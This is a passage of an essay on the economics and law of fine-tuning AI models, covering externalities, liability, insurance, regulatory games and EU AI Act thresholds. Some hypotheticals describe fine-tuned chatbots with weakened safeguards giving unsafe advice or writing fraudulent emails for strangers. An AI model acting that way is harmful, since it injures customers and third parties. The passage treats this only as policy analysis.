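| A public chatbot harms a paying user | Complaints, lost renewals, perhaps damages | Most of the loss | Some damage if the press names the base model | Usually little |
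| A fine-tuned model helps its user harm a stranger | Little, unless somebody traces the model | The user gains, unless caught | Some damage if the press names the base model | Nearly all of the loss |
| A firm posts a model online and others reuse it | Almost nothing | Reusers inherit faults they may not know about | Some damage, spread over many incidents | Anyone harmed through any copy |

The internal tool causes the smallest externality, because the insurer pays its adjusters while they correct mistakes. The insurer also loses money if the tool leads an adjuster to overpay a claim. But if the tool leads an adjuster to reject a valid claim from a pedestrian injured by a policyholder, the insurer saves money unless the pedestrian contests the decision. The pedestrian bears that loss despite having no contract with the insurer and no say in choosing it. An insurer that looks only for errors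 that cost it money will tend to miss wrongful rejections.

A policyholder with a flooded kitchen might ask the chatbot whether it is safe to turn the power back on. The base model would have said to wait for an electrician, but the fine-tuned one, trained on brisk and helpful replies, would say yes. By Pigou's definition the policyholder is B, the customer, so the resulting injury would not be an externality, even though the policyholder couldn't have known the chatbot had become less cautious. A visitor who is only comparing quotes has not paid or signed anything and is closer to an outsider, as is the neighbour if the house catches fire.

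The fraudulent email is the clearest externality of the four. The fraudster deserves most of the blame but is unlikely to compensate anyone harmed. The insurer did not want the email written and gained nothing from it, but only the insurer could have tested this chatbot before opening it to the public.

When a firm posts a model with weakened safeguards online, the model can harm people the firm has never heard of. Another company that builds on the model could test it first, so its own losses come mostly from not knowing about the weakened safeguards, but strangers harmed through its product have no way to test the model. Because the model was free, nobody can penalize a careless release by paying less for it.

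Posted models can harm strangers on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable image generators adapted to depict identifiable people, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women, with no suggestion that the women had consented. The subjects ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Most of the models were LoRA adapters, which a person can make from 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

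These makers set out to depict real people, often sexually, so the study is not evidence about the effects of benign fine-tuning. It counts models and downloads, not the images people made or the women those images hurt. But it establishes that cheap adapters can harm people who had no dealings with the maker, the host or the provider.

### What outsiders gain

Pigou applied the same definition to benefits, and thought scientific research was the most important example. Customization has produced many such benefits. Microsoft's researchers published LoRA, and every firm that trains an adapter now benefits without paying them. Alibaba gives away Qwen models that other people have adapted many thousands of times. Research findings and free models are close to public goods, which the IMF's *Externalities* treats as a special class of externality. The producer of a public good can't keep people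 from benefiting, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Firms have too little reason to produce these goods because most of the value goes to others.

Ordinary customization can help outsiders too. If fine-tuning makes the insurer's decisions more accurate, a pedestrian with a valid claim gets paid sooner.

A policy that charges developers for the harm their models cause but ignores the benefits could prevent releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a hobbyist's model is worth $5,000 to the hobbyist and $150,000 to the people who use it free, and causes $50,000 of expected harm to strangers. Releasing it is a net gain of $105,000. But a hobbyist who had to pay for the harm and received nothing for the benefits to others would lose $45,000 by releasing the model, and would keep it private. Pigou proposed taxing harms and subsidizing benefits, but a government would need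 to estimate both, and nobody has good estimates of either for fine-tuned models.

### A precaution worth taking that the firm skips

In an illustration with invented figures, a firm's fine-tuned model causes $100,000 of expected harm. Testing and repairing the model would cost $20,000 and cut the expected harm to $30,000. The firm bears 20% of any harm, through lost customers and occasional legal damages, and other people bear the rest.

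| | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $20,000 |
| Harm the firm bears | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Harm others bear | $80,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Taking care would cost the firm $20,000 and save it only $14,000 in harm, so the firm skips it and gains $6,000. This leaves everyone else $56,000 worse off, for a net social loss of $50,000.

A firm can have enough reason to take care even if it bears only part of the harm. Spending $20,000 on care that reduces harm by $70,000 pays for the firm if it bears at least 29% of the harm. This threshold falls as care gets cheaper. If the $4,450 that the insurer would spend on testing and repair achieved the same reduction, a firm bearing just over 6% of the harm would choose to spend it. Making tests cheaper, for example by sharing a set of insurance prompts across the industry, could therefore achieve some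 of what a change in the law would.

### Why the victims can't strike a deal

In the illustration, other people would gain $56,000 if the firm took care, and the firm would lose $6,000. If those people paid the firm $20,000 to test its model, both sides would be better off. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that people will make deals like this whenever bargaining costs nothing, and that the result will then be efficient whoever is legally responsible for the damage.

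Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. Either way, the third steer costs the rancher $3, so the herd ends up the same size, and the liability rule affects only how wealth is divided between the two.

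Coase also objected to treating such problems as one party harming another. He argued that preventing harm to one party harms the other, so the two harms have to be compared. Repairing a fine-tuned model, for example, frequently makes it refuse more requests that are harmless, which hurts the people who made them. Someone else might also be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. A bank that checks unusual payments might stop more fraud per dollar than an insurer that retrains its chatbot. For such reasons, Coase doubted that making polluters pay for the damage, or taxing them, was generally the right answer.

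The argument depends on low transaction costs, and Coase said they are often high. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The future targets of a fraudulent email don't know they will be targeted. If the $56,000 is spread over 100,000 people, each has 56 cents at stake, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. According to the IMF account, bargaining also requires well-defined rights and no uncertainty or hidden information. Strangers don't know that a firm has fine-tuned a model, let alone whether it tested the result.

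The provider and the customizing firm can bargain, since they usually have a contract already. They can agree that whichever of them can repair the model more cheaply will do it. But they will count only the harm that falls on one of them. Suppose the provider bears another 5% of the harm in the illustration through damage to its reputation. Together the two companies then bear 25%, so care saves them $17,500 but costs $20,000. Even a perfectly negotiated contract between them would therefore not require that care.

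Pigou noted that two parties can't fix this kind of problem by changing the contract between them, because the harm falls on somebody else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the point to AI supply chains, where contracts divide losses between the provider and the firm deploying the model but do nothing for the person harmed. Coase thought direct regulation might work better than bargaining when harm affects a vast number of people, as with smoke, though he warned that regulation has costs too.

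### How much care, and how many models

The discussion so far has covered only the firm's decision whether to test a model it was going to train anyway. The firm also decides how many models to fine-tune. Shavell calls the first decision the level of care and the second the level of activity, and shows that a liability rule can lead to the right level of one and the wrong level of the other.

Let x be what a firm spends on care for each model, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the harm an accident does. The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h. If the firm gains b(z) from fine-tuning z models, society is best off when b(z) − z(x + p(x)h) is as large as possible. An extra model is then worth having only if it brings in more than x* + p(x*)h, the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains.

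Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm it causes. The firm's costs are then the same as society's, so it chooses the right level of care and the right number of models to fine-tune. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. A firm that spends the required amount, x*, on each model owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Each extra model therefore costs it only x*, and it fine-tunes too many.

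Suppose a firm has five possible projects, each with the costs and harms in the illustration above. After subtracting training costs, but not the costs of care or harm, the projects are worth $90,000, $70,000, $55,000, $35,000 and $25,000.

| What the firm pays for | Does it test? | Models | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the harm | No | 5 | −$225,000 |
| Care, but none of the remaining harm | Yes | 5 | $25,000 |
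| Care and all the remaining harm | Yes | 3 | $65,000 |

Getting the firm to test makes a difference of $250,000, and getting it to drop the two weakest projects adds $40,000. With these figures, testing matters much more than the number of models, which would hardly matter if repairs brought the remaining harm close to zero. The number of models becomes the bigger problem when repairs don't work well.

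Courts rarely try to decide how much of an activity is too much, probably because they lack the information. A judge can ask for a firm's test report, but would have to second-guess the firm's engineers to decide that it should never have fine-tuned the model because a longer prompt would have been good enough. Yet needless fine-tuning may be common, if Andrew Ng's guess is right. Shavell (2005), a longer survey also called *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the negligence rule has the same weakness with any precaution a court can't observe. A firm that trains five adapters and releases the one that happened to pass a safety test might look just as careful as a firm whose adapters all passed.

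### Firms that can't pay and harm nobody can trace

Liability can't work as intended on a firm that has too little money to pay damages. Economists call such firms judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how they behave. Suppose the $100,000 of expected harm in the illustration is a 10% chance of a $1 million loss, and care reduces the chance to 3%. The firm is liable for the full loss but has only $200,000 available for damages. Its expected payment is $20,000 without care and $6,000 with it. Care therefore saves the firm $14,000, the same as when it bore 20% of the harm, so it again skips the testing. It would need about $286,000 available for damages before testing was worth the cost.

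Judgment-proof firms, which lack the assets to pay for all the harm they might cause, take too many risks because they keep the profits and pay only part of the losses. The hobbyists and very small companies that gain most from cheaper training are also the least able to pay damages.

A firm that can pay damages may still avoid them if victims can't identify it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the disappearing defendant problem. If victims trace one harm in five to the model that caused it, full damages in those cases again make the firm bear only 20% of the total. Shavell's standard solution is to raise damages to h/q, where h is the harm and q is the chance of being held liable. The expected payment then equals the harm, so a one-in-five chance calls for damages of five times the harm.

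In the illustration, damages of about 1.43 times the harm would persuade the firm to test, but it would then bear only 29% of the harm and would still fine-tune too many models. A fivefold award would correct that, but a firm with $200,000 can't pay $5 million. Multiplying damages doesn't help with developers who are both poor and hard to find, such as someone who posts a model under a pseudonym.

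Going to court is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. People with small losses won't sue, even when the threat of a lawsuit would have persuaded a firm to run an $11 test.

### Whether reputation is enough

The risk of losing customers after an accident may be enough to make a firm invest in safety, even without the threat of a lawsuit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models one provider and several competing firms that use its language model. Accidents such as unqualified legal advice damage the firms' reputations or lead to regulatory penalties, and both the firms and the provider can pay for more safety training to reduce this harm. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit, because a firm that lowers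 its costs also takes business from rivals. The provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefit.

This supports the objection, but only when accidents cost the firm something, as Tsoy assumes they do. The model is also limited to less severe errors, and a stranger's loss affects a firm's decision only if it leads to bad publicity or a penalty. That is quite likely in the flooded-kitchen case, since an injured policyholder will complain and other policyholders may hear about it. Damage to its reputation could easily make the insurer bear 29% of that harm. In the fraudulent email case, the insurer's customers have no reason to leave, because none of them lost anything and nobody knows which chatbot wrote the email.

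Trout (2025) similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces add to the pressure from liability when a product injures its buyers, but provide too little discipline when a catastrophic accident harms other people.

To settle this, researchers could track firms' sales and renewals after well-publicized chatbot failures, separating failures that hurt customers from those that hurt strangers. If firms lost about as much business in both cases, and the loss was a large fraction of the harm, reputation would be providing most of the incentive to prevent harm. Records of what firms test would also help. The warranty-claims project described earlier evaluated accuracy and usability, which customers notice, but not refusals. One project proves little, especially since its model wasn't a public chatbot, but a survey that found the same pattern across public chatbots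 would count heavily against the objection.

### Whether insurance is enough

A liability insurer has its own money at risk, so it has reason to check the precautions of the firms it covers. Using the illustration's figures, suppose courts make the firm pay for all the harm. A fair premium for full cover would then be $100,000 without testing and $30,000 with it. If the insurer can see the test results and prices accordingly, the firm saves $70,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on testing. If the insurer can't see them, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no reason to test. This weakening of incentives is called moral hazard.

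Firms too small to pay damages in full usually won't buy this insurance voluntarily. The firm with $200,000 expects to pay $20,000 in damages without insurance, so it won't spend $30,000 or more on a premium. A government could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and reduce care when they can't. Compulsory insurance may also shut out some small firms whose work would have been worthwhile.

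Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects insurance to reduce harm only when insurers' monitoring outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. That analysis concerns developers of frontier models, which could cause much larger accidents than an insurer's chatbot could. Trout sees less room for insurance to improve on existing incentives for small risks in general.

Many American insurers are now trying to avoid the risk. Standard business liability policies used to cover AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that in January 2026 the organization that drafts the industry's standard wording introduced optional clauses to exclude generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Lyons thinks the insurers' concern is reasonable,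 since one faulty system can cause thousands of identical claims at once and insurers have little history on which to base prices.

Insurers began filing these exclusions with state regulators in the second half of 2025. An insurance marketplace counted 4,078 state-level records as of the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Travelers, which trained a model on its own documents, had filed to exclude generative AI by April, as had Chubb and AIG (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

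A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have one in their policy. A lawyer quoted in Jergler (2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*) expects that to become clear only as policies come up for renewal. According to Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI, which leaves room for dispute over each claim. The head of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

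Excluding AI from liability policies could make some firms more careful but reduce the compensation that victims of other firms receive. A wealthy firm without cover has more reason to test because it has to pay for its own accidents, but when a poor firm can't pay, its victims can no longer collect from an insurer. Some harms, such as money lost to a fraudulent email, may never have been insured under these policies because they involve neither bodily injury nor property damage.

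Lyons compares the exclusions to those for hacking about twenty years ago, when insurers removed it from standard policies and a large market in dedicated cyber insurance grew up. Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when the standard forms changed, whereas no state-approved product yet replaces the AI cover that insurers are removing. If one appears, its prices would be good evidence on this objection. If premiums fell when a firm showed good safety test results after fine-tuning, insurers would be rewarding care. Comparing the claims of insured firms with those of similar uninsured firms would be better evidence, because it would show whether the monitoring outweighs the moral hazard.

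### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The objection that unguarded models are freely available is different because it would justify the firm's decision to skip testing. Suppose 80% of the harm in the illustration would have happened without the firm's fine-tuned model, because the wrongdoers would have downloaded another one. The firm's model then adds only $20,000 of harm. Care reduces that to $6,000, so society would spend $20,000 to prevent $14,000 of harm. Care is worth its cost only if at least 29% of the harm would not otherwise have occurred.

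The firm that bears 20% of the real harm it causes thus gains $14,000 from taking care. Society gains the same amount when care is taken by the firm 80% of whose harm would have happened anyway. An observer would see both firms skip care, but only the first has done something wrong. Shavell gives a related reason for holding injurers responsible only for harm they caused: charging a firm for accidents that would have happened without it can make a worthwhile business unprofitable.

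How much of the harm would happen anyway probably depends on who is using the model. A determined fraudster can easily download a model that won't refuse. The policyholder in the flooded kitchen isn't looking for an unguarded model, and would most likely have called an electrician if the insurer's chatbot had urged caution. The objection is therefore strong for deliberate misuse, the clearest externality, but weak for accidents to customers, which mostly aren't externalities.

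Some people fall in between, such as someone who is angry at an ex-partner and has a chatbot open but wouldn't bother to find and install a special model. The deepfake study offers a hint about them. Anyone with 20 pictures and a good graphics card can make an adapter depicting a particular person, yet people downloaded ready-made ones about 15 million times. This suggests that convenience matters to many users, although Hawkins and colleagues didn't measure how many would have made their own if they had found nothing to download.

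The objection is also stronger for one firm than for all firms together. Suppose 100 public chatbots will all write the same fraudulent email, and a fraudster who is refused by one tries the next. Fixing a single chatbot would prevent almost no fraud, so each firm can truthfully say its model adds almost no harm. Fixing all 100 might prevent a lot of fraud, depending on how many fraudsters would download a model instead. Industry-wide rules could therefore be worthwhile even where a lawsuit against one firm would not be.

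Investigators could learn a lot by recording which model an offender used and what else they had tried. Researchers could also run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a fraud. All of them could use the uncensored models already online, and half would also get a company chatbot whose safeguards had been weakened by fine-tuning. If the two groups did equally well, the chatbot would add little for people willing to make an effort. To learn about people less willing to make an effort, a firm could compare repaired and unrepaired versions of its public chatbot and follow up with users who received a refusal to see whether they gave up.

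## How provider and customizing firm divide the safety work

A provider and a customizing firm can both make a model safer, but each would rather the other paid for it. In one economic model of this problem, a weak safety rule aimed only at the customizing firm can make the finished product less safe, because the provider responds by doing less safety work. But this analysis assumes that fine-tuning never makes a model less safe. When it does, the same rule can help.

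### Who improves the model

In *Fine-tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) treat customization as a three-step game. First, the provider and the firm agree to split the revenue, with the provider getting a share δ and the firm 1 − δ. The provider then builds a model with performance α0. Finally, the firm can raise the performance to α1, which determines the revenue. Each company pays for its own work.

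In the last step, the firm can contribute (improve the model before selling it), free-ride (sell it unimproved) or abstain (not use it). If the firm's profit has a single peak, its choice depends mostly on whether it would make money selling the model as it is, and whether its share of the revenue from a small improvement would cover the cost of making it.

| Selling the model as it is | A small improvement | What the firm does |
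|---|---|---|
| Profitable | Profitable | Contributes |
| Profitable | Unprofitable | Free-rides |
| Unprofitable | Unprofitable | Abstains |
| Unprofitable | Profitable | Contributes if a larger improvement would cover its costs, otherwise abstains |

Sharing revenue discourages improvements that would raise the two companies' combined profit. Suppose the firm keeps half the revenue and could spend $10,000 on an improvement that brings in $15,000. Together the companies would gain $5,000, but the firm would receive only $7,500 and lose $2,500, so it wouldn't make the improvement.

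A provider that could dictate the revenue split wouldn't always take everything, because a firm with no share has no reason to contribute. In the version where costs rise with the square of the improvement, suppose the firm can improve the model at half the provider's cost. The provider then earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue, which gives it a third more profit than taking all of it. The provider also invests more when more firms use its model, since it collects a share from each.

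### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator who can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies can improve. The provider's model has safety β0, the finished product has safety β1, and revenue is rβ1. The two profits are:

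- provider: δrβ1 − c0β0²
- customizing firm: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

The constants c0 and c1 measure how expensive safety work is for each company. Suppose r = 4, δ = 1/2 and c0 = c1 = 1, in arbitrary units. Each company then receives 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product.

The firm moves last, so it takes β0 as given. Each extra unit of safety earns it 2 at a marginal cost of 2(β1 − β0), so it stops after adding 1. The provider knows the firm will add 1 whatever β0 is, so its own profit is 2(β0 + 1) − β0², which is highest when β0 = 1. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

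Now suppose the regulator requires the firm's product to have a safety of at least 1.8. The product already exceeds that floor, but the rule gives the provider a reason to stop investing. Without the rule, if the provider invested nothing, the product would end up at 1. With it, the firm has to bring the product up to 1.8 or leave the market. Complying costs the firm 1.8² = 3.24 and earns it 3.6, so it stays, for a profit of 0.36. The provider collects 3.6 without spending anything, which is more than the 3 it makes without the rule, so it stops investing and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

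With a floor of θ, a provider that does nothing earns 2θ, which exceeds 3 when θ is above 1.5. Any floor between 1.5 and 2 therefore backfires.

| Floor on the firm | Provider adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
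| 3 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 |

A strict floor on the firm does raise safety. With the floor at 3, the firm would lose money if it did all the safety work, so the provider does just enough to keep the firm in the market. The provider also ends up with all the profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level backfires in every game of this form, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue. The range of harmful floors widens as the provider's share grows. In the example, floors from about 1.26 to 2 backfire when δ is 3/4.

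They also studied a version in which the companies can improve performance as well as safety, and solved it for 49,686 combinations of safety floors and revenue splits. Weak floors that applied mainly to the firm again reduced safety. In one example with a single provider and three firms, a floor on the firms made two of the three products less safe.

### Floors for both companies

The regulator can prevent the fall to 1.8 by also requiring the provider's model to reach 0.8. If the provider does only that much, it earns 3.6 − 0.64 = 2.96, slightly less than the 3 it earns by investing 1. It therefore goes back to investing 1, and the product returns to a safety of 2. The floor works even though it is lower than the level the provider chose before there were any rules.

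Higher safety floors can leave both companies better off. If the provider's model must reach a safety level of 2 and the finished product must reach 4, each company adds 2 and earns 8 − 4 = 4. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 3 to 4.

The companies could make the same investments without a regulator, but the provider can't rely on the firm to do its part. Once the provider has invested 2, the firm earns 5 by adding 1 but only 4 by adding 2. The provider would then be left with 2, so it doesn't make the investment. The floors prevent this by committing both companies in advance. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. A contract requiring the firm to pass a safety test could have the same effect, if the test is reliable and the provider can enforce the contract.

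A floor on the provider alone also raises safety in this example. If the provider must contribute 1.2, the firm still adds only 1, so final safety is 2.2. The provider's profit falls to 2.96 and the firm's rises to 3.4.

Other work also favours giving each company some responsibility. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that providers could test models before release, while firms that modify them work within clear operating limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws a similar lesson from the economics of accident law, that when several parties can reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the loss tends to invest too little in reducing it.

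### Whether the provider would really cut back

The calculations above fix the revenue split at one half. In the full game, the companies negotiate the split after the regulator announces the floors, so a firm that expects the provider to do nothing can demand a larger share. Laufer and colleagues found that backfiring still occurred under several standard theories of bargaining in an example with a floor 2% below the unregulated level.

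Renegotiation can still make a large difference. Nash bargaining, a standard theory, assumes the companies choose the split that maximizes the product of their profits. In the r = 4 example with a floor of 1.8, this lowers the provider's share to just under 20%, and the floor no longer reduces safety. At 19%, for instance, the provider earns 1.38 if it invests 0.38 and 1.37 if it invests nothing, so it invests. The firm adds 1.62, and safety stays at 2. Only floors between about 1.86 and 2 still reduce safety, by at most 7%.

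A large customer such as Harvey might be able to negotiate terms like these. The insurer, which pays list prices, probably couldn't, so a fixed split may describe its position better. Neither version closely matches the usual arrangement, because most of the providers described earlier charge by the token or by the hour and don't take a share of the customer's revenue.

Tsoy finds no backfiring in the model of competing firms described earlier, and attributes the difference to the simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining in Laufer and colleagues' game. An especially important difference is how firms respond to the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firm adds 1 however safe the base model is, so any safety the provider leaves out is missing from the product. Tsoy's firms aim for a target level of safety and add whatever the provider has not. A floor therefore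 has no effect if it is below that target, and never reduces investment if it is above.

An insurer with a fixed budget for safety work would behave more like the firm in Laufer and colleagues' game. An insurer that keeps repairing its model until it passes a test would behave more like one of Tsoy's firms. Researchers could learn which behavior is more common by checking whether firms do less testing and repair after a provider releases a safer base model.

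Tsoy also shows that it may not matter how a regulator divides a given amount of liability between the provider and the firms. If the provider has to pay more of it, the provider raises its fees to compensate, and both safety and profits stay the same. Coase's rancher and farmer reached a similar result through bargaining. Increasing the total liability can raise or lower safety. It gives the companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the product less profitable, so they gain less by investing in it. The second effect can be larger when safety training can't prevent most of the added costs.

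### Rules about openness

A regulator can also influence whether firms get access to a model they can fine-tune. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) analyse such rules in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. The provider chooses an openness level ω, from near 0 for a closed model to 1 for a model with every component public and no restrictions on use. If ω is below the regulator's threshold θ, the provider pays a penalty p, which represents the cost of meeting the rules for closed models.

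Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the firm but also leaves it with the cost of running the model. The firm improves the model's performance by

ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2,

where c is the running cost per unit of performance. With δ = 1/2 and c = 0.01, the improvement is about 0.03 when ω is 0.1, 0.19 when ω is 0.5, and 0.50 when the model is fully open.

For the provider, opening the model means paying to document and release it and giving up some revenue. In return, it gains reputation and saves on hosting. It prefers to stay closed if

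p < θ[α0 + (δ − ε − c)α1],

where ε is the reputational reward per unit of performance. The right-hand side is the net cost of opening the model just enough to meet the threshold.

If the penalty is too low, the provider pays it and keeps the model closed, and the firm does no more fine-tuning than before. If the penalty is high enough, the provider opens the model exactly as far as the threshold requires, and the firm fine-tunes more. Both companies can gain when the base model is weak, because the firm's improvements bring in enough extra revenue, but when the base model is strong, the firm gains at the provider's expense. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the provider may withdraw the model.

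A regulator who raises the threshold without raising the penalty can get less fine-tuning, because the provider may decide it is cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply. More openness doesn't always lead to more fine-tuning either. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which partial openness leads the first firms in a market to fine-tune less as a way of competing with later entrants, which leaves providers, firms and consumers all worse off than with no openness.

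Qiu and colleagues generally treat openness and better performance as good, but acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks. If ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards, a rule that leads providers to release their weights will produce both better specialized models and more models with weakened safeguards.

### When fine-tuning removes safety

In the backfiring game, the finished product can't be less safe than the base model, but in the experiments described earlier, training on general instructions often weakened refusals. *SoSBench* (2025) tested six models specialized in scientific subjects and found that they offered no added safety. According to the paper, training on specialist material can erode safeguards, and further safety training often doesn't repair enough of the damage.

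Laufer and colleagues don't work out what happens in that case, but their equations are easy to adapt. Suppose only a fraction k of the provider's safety survives fine-tuning. The finished product then has safety

β1 = kβ0 + x,

where x is the firm's own safety work, which costs it x². With the same numbers as before, the firm still adds 1. The provider now receives 2k for each unit it invests instead of 2, so it invests k instead of 1. Final safety is 1 + k².

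If half the provider's safety survives fine-tuning, the provider invests 0.5, of which 0.25 remains in the product. Final safety is 1.25 instead of 2. Fine-tuning lowers safety here both by destroying some of the provider's work and by giving the provider less reason to do it.

This also changes the effect of the floors. A floor on the firm now lowers safety only if it is set between 1 + k²/2 and 1 + k², which is 1.125 to 1.25 when k is 1/2. The floor of 1.8, which lowered safety from 2 to 1.8 in the original game, now raises it from 1.25 to 1.8. A floor on the provider becomes less effective, because even if the base model has to reach 1, only 0.5 of that survives in the product.

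The value of k depends on the firm's data. If k is close to 1, as it may be after training on maths problems, the original warning about weak rules still applies. But a rule that covers only the base model can miss most of the problem if k is low, as it may be after training on Alpaca.

The game also leaves out prompting, which would keep the provider's safety work intact. A strict safety floor on fine-tuned models might lead some firms to write a longer prompt instead. That would be a good result for firms that didn't need to fine-tune.

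### Safety that earns no revenue

In Laufer and colleagues' game, every unit of safety brings in revenue. This assumption is reasonable for preventing errors that customers notice, but much less so for refusing to write a fraudulent email, because the refusal protects someone who isn't a customer.

Suppose instead that the product earns 8 however safe it is, and the companies split this equally. Neither then has any reason to protect strangers, so both invest nothing and safety is 0. A floor of 1.8 on the firm alone raises safety to 1.8, and it can't backfire because the provider had no voluntary safety work to withdraw. The firm pays 3.24 and keeps a profit of 0.76. Dividing the work would still be cheaper. If the regulator required 0.9 from the provider and 1.8 from the finished product, each company would pay 0.81, for a total of 1.62.

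The backfiring result is therefore a reason for caution when regulating safety that customers already pay for, but a poor reason to avoid regulating customizing firms when the main concern is harm to strangers.

The game's account of who benefits from a rule also leaves out people outside the two companies. The "both players" who are better off under some floors are the provider and the firm, and the size of those floors depends on what the two companies want. In *Fine-tuning Games*, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of social welfare would include consumers and other outsiders, and leave that for later research. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* includes consumers. It finds, for example, that encouraging price competition between firms helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, because lower prices also give firms less reason to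 improve their models through fine-tuning. But it doesn't count harm to people who never buy the product.

Tsoy extends the analysis to direct harm to consumers and finds that counting it doesn't always justify spending more on safety. Safer models reduce firms' costs, so firms sell more. If training can't prevent much of the harm, the extra sales can cause more harm than the training prevents. The same could be true of harm to strangers.

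The safety level that is best for the companies can be lower than the level that is best for everyone. Suppose that in the original example, with r = 4 and no loss of safety from fine-tuning, each unit of safety also spares strangers 2 units of harm. The companies' combined profit is highest when final safety is 4, and each company then earns 4. Counting the benefit to strangers, the best level is 6, with each company adding 3. Each company then earns 12 − 9 = 3. Compared with no rules, the companies earn the same and strangers are better off by 8. Companies that lobbied for regulation in this market would want a minimum of 4 for the finished product and would resist raising it to 6.

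## How law and contracts assign responsibility

If the insurer's fine-tuned chatbot helps a stranger commit fraud, the victim will probably bear the loss under both European and American law. The EU's rules on foundation models almost never apply to a firm that fine-tunes one. Such a firm can be held liable under liability law, but that law protects people against injury and property damage much better than against stolen money. Contracts can shift a loss between the provider and the firm, but they don't compensate the victim.

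### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

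The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning turns a firm into a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a firm becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

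Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near that line. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes Inkling on 30 million tokens, and each token takes as much computing as it did in the original training. The insurer's share is then

30 million ÷ 45 trillion ≈ 0.00000067,

or less than one part in a million. The threshold is about 500,000 times higher. To reach it, the insurer would have to train on 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $99 million even at $6.60 per million, Tinker's price for the smaller Qwen3.5-397B.

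A firm that can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the base model uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the base model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the insurer's run on Qwen3-8B would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/23,000 of the lower threshold. Harvey's two months on 150 GPUs would use about 3 × 10²³ operations, assuming each GPU managed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. That is roughly a tenth of the higher threshold, which would apply if Kimi K3 counts as a model with systemic risk.

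The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects firms that modify models to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The test is useful because a firm can check it before training and because it spares thousands of small companies from hiring a lawyer.

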